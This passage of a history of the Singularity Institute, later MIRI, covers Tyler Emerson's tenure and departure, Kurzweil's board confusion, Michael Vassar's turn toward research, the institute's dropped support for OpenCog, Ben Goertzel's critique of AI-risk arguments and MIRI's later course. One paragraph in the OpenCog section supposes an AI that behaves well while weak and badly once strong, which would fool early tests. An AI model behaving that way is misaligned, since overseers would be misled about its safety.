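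Emerson's pay is less clear. *SIAI* reports that total officer pay jumped in 2006, when the institute began paying its key officers salaries, and then fell steadily. Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20 percent in 2008. If total officer pay fell that year, other officers must have received less. Emerson is the obvious candidate, but the review gives no figure for him. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to the tax forms for every year he was director, and such forms normally list each officer's pay.

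The review also found a bookkeeping error from Emerson's time. The 2006 form opens the year with $95,105, which is $70,179 less than the previous year's figures imply. The reviewer thought the institute had probably left some of its 2005 program costs out of the earlier calculation, and concluded that no money was missing.

Kurzweil had been on the advisory board since 2004, and by January 2008 the institute also counted him as one of its five directors, along with Emerson, Brian and Sabine Atkins and Michael Raimondi. In a 2013 comment under *The Singularity Wars*, a user called lukeprog wrote that Kurzweil "didn't know he was on the Board" for most of the time he was supposedly on it, because of "a miscommunication between Tyler Emerson and Ray Kurzweil". The commenter also thought Kurzweil had attended one board meeting at most.

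The user lukeprog was Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. He based his account on minutes of board meetings, but he qualified it with "as far as I can tell" and said it all happened before his time; he first came to the institute as an intern in 2011. Fox accepted the correction and edited what he had written about Kurzweil and the board.

Neither Emerson nor Kurzweil seems to have publicly explained the misunderstanding. Kurzweil may have thought he was still an adviser. Advisers mostly lend their names and opinions, whereas directors are legally responsible for overseeing a charity and its executive director. Emerson was also a director, which left four others to supervise him, and if Muehlhauser read the minutes correctly, Kurzweil did not know he was one of them.

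## The handover to Michael Vassar and the record since 2009

The San Jose summit of October 25, 2008, is the last firmly dated event of Emerson's time as director. Michael Vassar later introduced himself as the institute's president in MIRI's post *Introducing Myself*, which Timelines dates to February 16, 2009. He wrote that he had been taking over the management "over the last few weeks" and asked prospective volunteers, donors and researchers to contact him rather than Emerson.

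The handover therefore probably took place in January or early February 2009, which makes Emerson's tenure a little under five years. Emerson could have stopped working sooner, but Vassar would have had less reason to redirect Emerson's mail if he had been gone for months. Timelines also puts the departure in early 2009, citing the institute's page of recent accomplishments.

Somebody evidently updated the names in the surviving copy of Vassar's 2009 post after it was published. The copy calls the institute MIRI, a name it took in 2013, and gives an email address at a domain the institute began using that year. This doesn't affect the post's date, but it means the wording is not fully reliable.

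Vassar gave no reason for the change. He mentioned Emerson only to redirect Emerson's correspondence, and no farewell message from Emerson is known. Twenty months after Vassar's post, Ben Goertzel, who was the institute's director of research when Vassar took over, wrote in passing that Emerson "passed the leadership" to Vassar. The phrase suggests an orderly handover, but Goertzel did not explain why Emerson left.

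By July, Vassar had also replaced Emerson as the summit's press contact. The Singularity Institute (2009) listed Vassar's name and phone number at the end of a press release for the fourth summit, planned for October 3 and 4 at the 92nd Street Y in New York.

### What Vassar planned to do

Vassar had supported the institute since its founding, and wrote that he had played "a major role in arranging matching funds" for its 2007 Challenge Grant. This was almost certainly the drive that Emerson publicized on Boing Boing, so Vassar deserves part of the credit for the larger sums the institute raised late in Emerson's tenure.

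Vassar came from SirGroovy.com, a music licensing company he had founded in New York. He had a degree in biochemistry and an MBA, and had served in the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan. Unlike Emerson, as far as anyone can tell, he had also written about dangerous technology before he ran the institute. For example, he and the researcher Robert Freitas had written an analysis of the risks of advanced nanotechnology.

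In 2004 the institute had hired Emerson to manage, market and raise money. Vassar promised to build on successes such as the summit, but most of his announcement was about research. He wanted to recruit more research fellows, survey experts on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be, and give grants to outside scholars. His example was Shane Legg, who had won a prize from the institute's Canadian branch for a work on machine superintelligence and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

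Anna Salamon, Steven Rayhawk and others were already well into a project for which they had developed software that combined a person's judgments about future technologies and looked for contradictions between them. Suppose someone gives a 70 percent chance that computers will emulate a human brain by 2040, and is sure that this would lead to human-level AI within the same year. That person cannot consistently give human-level AI by 2040 only a 50 percent chance. After seeing the conflict, the person can change one of the estimates and plan from a consistent set.

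According to Timelines, work on this software began in 2008, and it went online around October 2009 as a website called The Uncertain Future. The institute also started a summer intern program in 2008. The turn toward research therefore began before Emerson left, though it went further under Vassar, who oversaw a new Visiting Fellows Program for students in 2009.

*SIAI*, a donor's tax review, describes 2009 as cheaper and more productive than 2008, with a larger summit as well as the new fellowships. That year, fellows and staff presented papers at two conferences on computing and philosophy. The comparison favors Vassar, but it covers only one year, and some of the work had begun earlier. Yudkowsky finished his long series of essays on rationality in April 2009, for example, but had written many of them while Emerson was director.

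### OpenCog loses its sponsor

Emerson's departure had a clearer effect on OpenCog, an open-source project to build strong AI, which its developers called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The software had a shared store of knowledge that many programs could read and change. Researchers could plug in their own learning or reasoning programs, which a scheduler would run, so they could test one idea about intelligence without building a whole system around it. The project also had its own design for a complete AGI, called OpenCogPrime.

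The institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, started the OpenCog project together. Novamente donated code and designs it had developed from 2001 to 2007. According to *The Open Cognition Project*, a copy of the front page of OpenCog's wiki from early 2009, the institute began funding two developers in January 2008, Gustavo Gama full-time and Joel Pitt part-time. Google paid eleven students to write code that summer. In October about 30 people attended a developers' meeting in Mountain View, and the organizers said interest from the Singularity Summit had increased turnout. The wiki still listed the institute as a founding sponsor and a major source of funding.

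In 2004 the institute had promised not to start any very dangerous project without a proof of safety. OpenCog had no such proof, though its stated aims included safety tools and protocols. The grant was consistent with the promise only if OpenCog, as a young AGI project, posed no serious danger. That was a reasonable view of a framework with two paid developers and some students, but the project's long-term goal was to speed up AGI.

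Goertzel (2010) wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the institute had been "instrumental" in getting OpenCog started, but that its relationship with the project "diminished substantially" when Vassar took over. Goertzel had taken the title of director of research while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, but he never directed any of the institute's other research. He gave up the title "after a bit of delay" once the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus.

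This account comes from one partner, Goertzel, who had lost a funder, but he didn't sound bitter. He was still an adviser to the institute, praised its summits and wrote that he enjoyed working with Vassar on the board of another organization, Humanity+. Other evidence fits his account. Vassar's announcement includes a long list of research plans but does not mention OpenCog. *SIAI* reproduces a list of the institute's work in 2009 in which Goertzel is still director of research at that October's summit, which is consistent with the delay.

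The institute does not seem to have published its reasons for dropping the project. The timing suggests that Emerson had been one of the project's main supporters there, that Vassar had other priorities, or both.

Goertzel did describe a disagreement that would have made the partnership difficult under any director. He used the name "Scary Idea" for the belief that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from what he had heard and read from people around the institute:

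1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with only roughly human values could soon drift far from them.
3. An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to set off an intelligence explosion, which people would have little hope of stopping.
4. Unless the AGI had a provably friendly design, the result would probably be a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

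Goertzel found the first claim plausible and doubted the other three. He argued that human values had changed a great deal over history and seemed fairly robust. He thought an intelligence explosion was very unlikely until a system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and study how they behaved. People could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build a limited AGI to guard against dangerous technologies.

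He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because a proof would apply to a mathematical model of a computer, while a real machine obeys physical laws that scientists might revise. His better objection was that nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into a precise goal, which also applied to the institute's 2004 alternative to Asimov's laws. But if safety is that hard to define, it is also hard to check by watching an artificial toddler. A system could behave well while weak and badly once strong, in which case Goertzel's early experiments would be falsely reassuring.

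The two sides mainly disagreed about whether people would get a clear warning while they could still stop. If they would, the institute had been right to help fund OpenCog in 2008, because experiments would teach researchers things that theory could not. If the warning came too late, the institute had helped fund work that brought the danger closer. According to Goertzel, the institute's researchers were not trying to do any practical AGI work by 2010.

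### Emerson after the institute

No later job of Emerson's can be confirmed. Many people are called Tyler Emerson, so a company biography or conference program with that name proves little unless it mentions the Singularity Institute or another part of his known career. He had worked with Kurzweil for years, but no source places him on the staff of Singularity University, the separate organization that Kurzweil helped found.

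The later careers of some of his colleagues are much better documented. According to Timelines, Vassar left in 2012 to start MetaMed, a company that sold personalized medical research, and Anissimov stayed at the institute until January 2013. Emerson may just have taken a job with less publicity. Most of the public traces he left as director were announcements and press releases he had sent out himself, so they would have stopped once he had no events or fundraising drives to promote.

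He also received little notice in the institute's later accounts of its work. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) singles out Vassar and Amy Willey, who had organized later summits, for their part in the conference's success. It does not name Emerson, who had led two of the seven summits and helped to run the first. The history on MIRI's website does not name him either, but it covers the summit in one sentence and names very few people besides the founders.

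### The summit and the institute since then

The newsletter announced that Singularity University had acquired the summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two, and announced the new name on January 30, 2013. Most of the money from the sale was to go into a separate fund for a team working on Friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who had been executive director since November 2011, wrote that the institute had spent 12 years mostly on building a movement and could now put a much larger share of its money into research. Singularity University did not continue the summit in its old form.

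Nate Soares succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. MIRI now works mainly to inform the public and policymakers of that danger, and also researches how governments could control AI development. It wants all AI development to stop until somebody has worked out how to make superintelligent AI safe, a far longer delay than the one Kip had suggested to Emerson in 2006.
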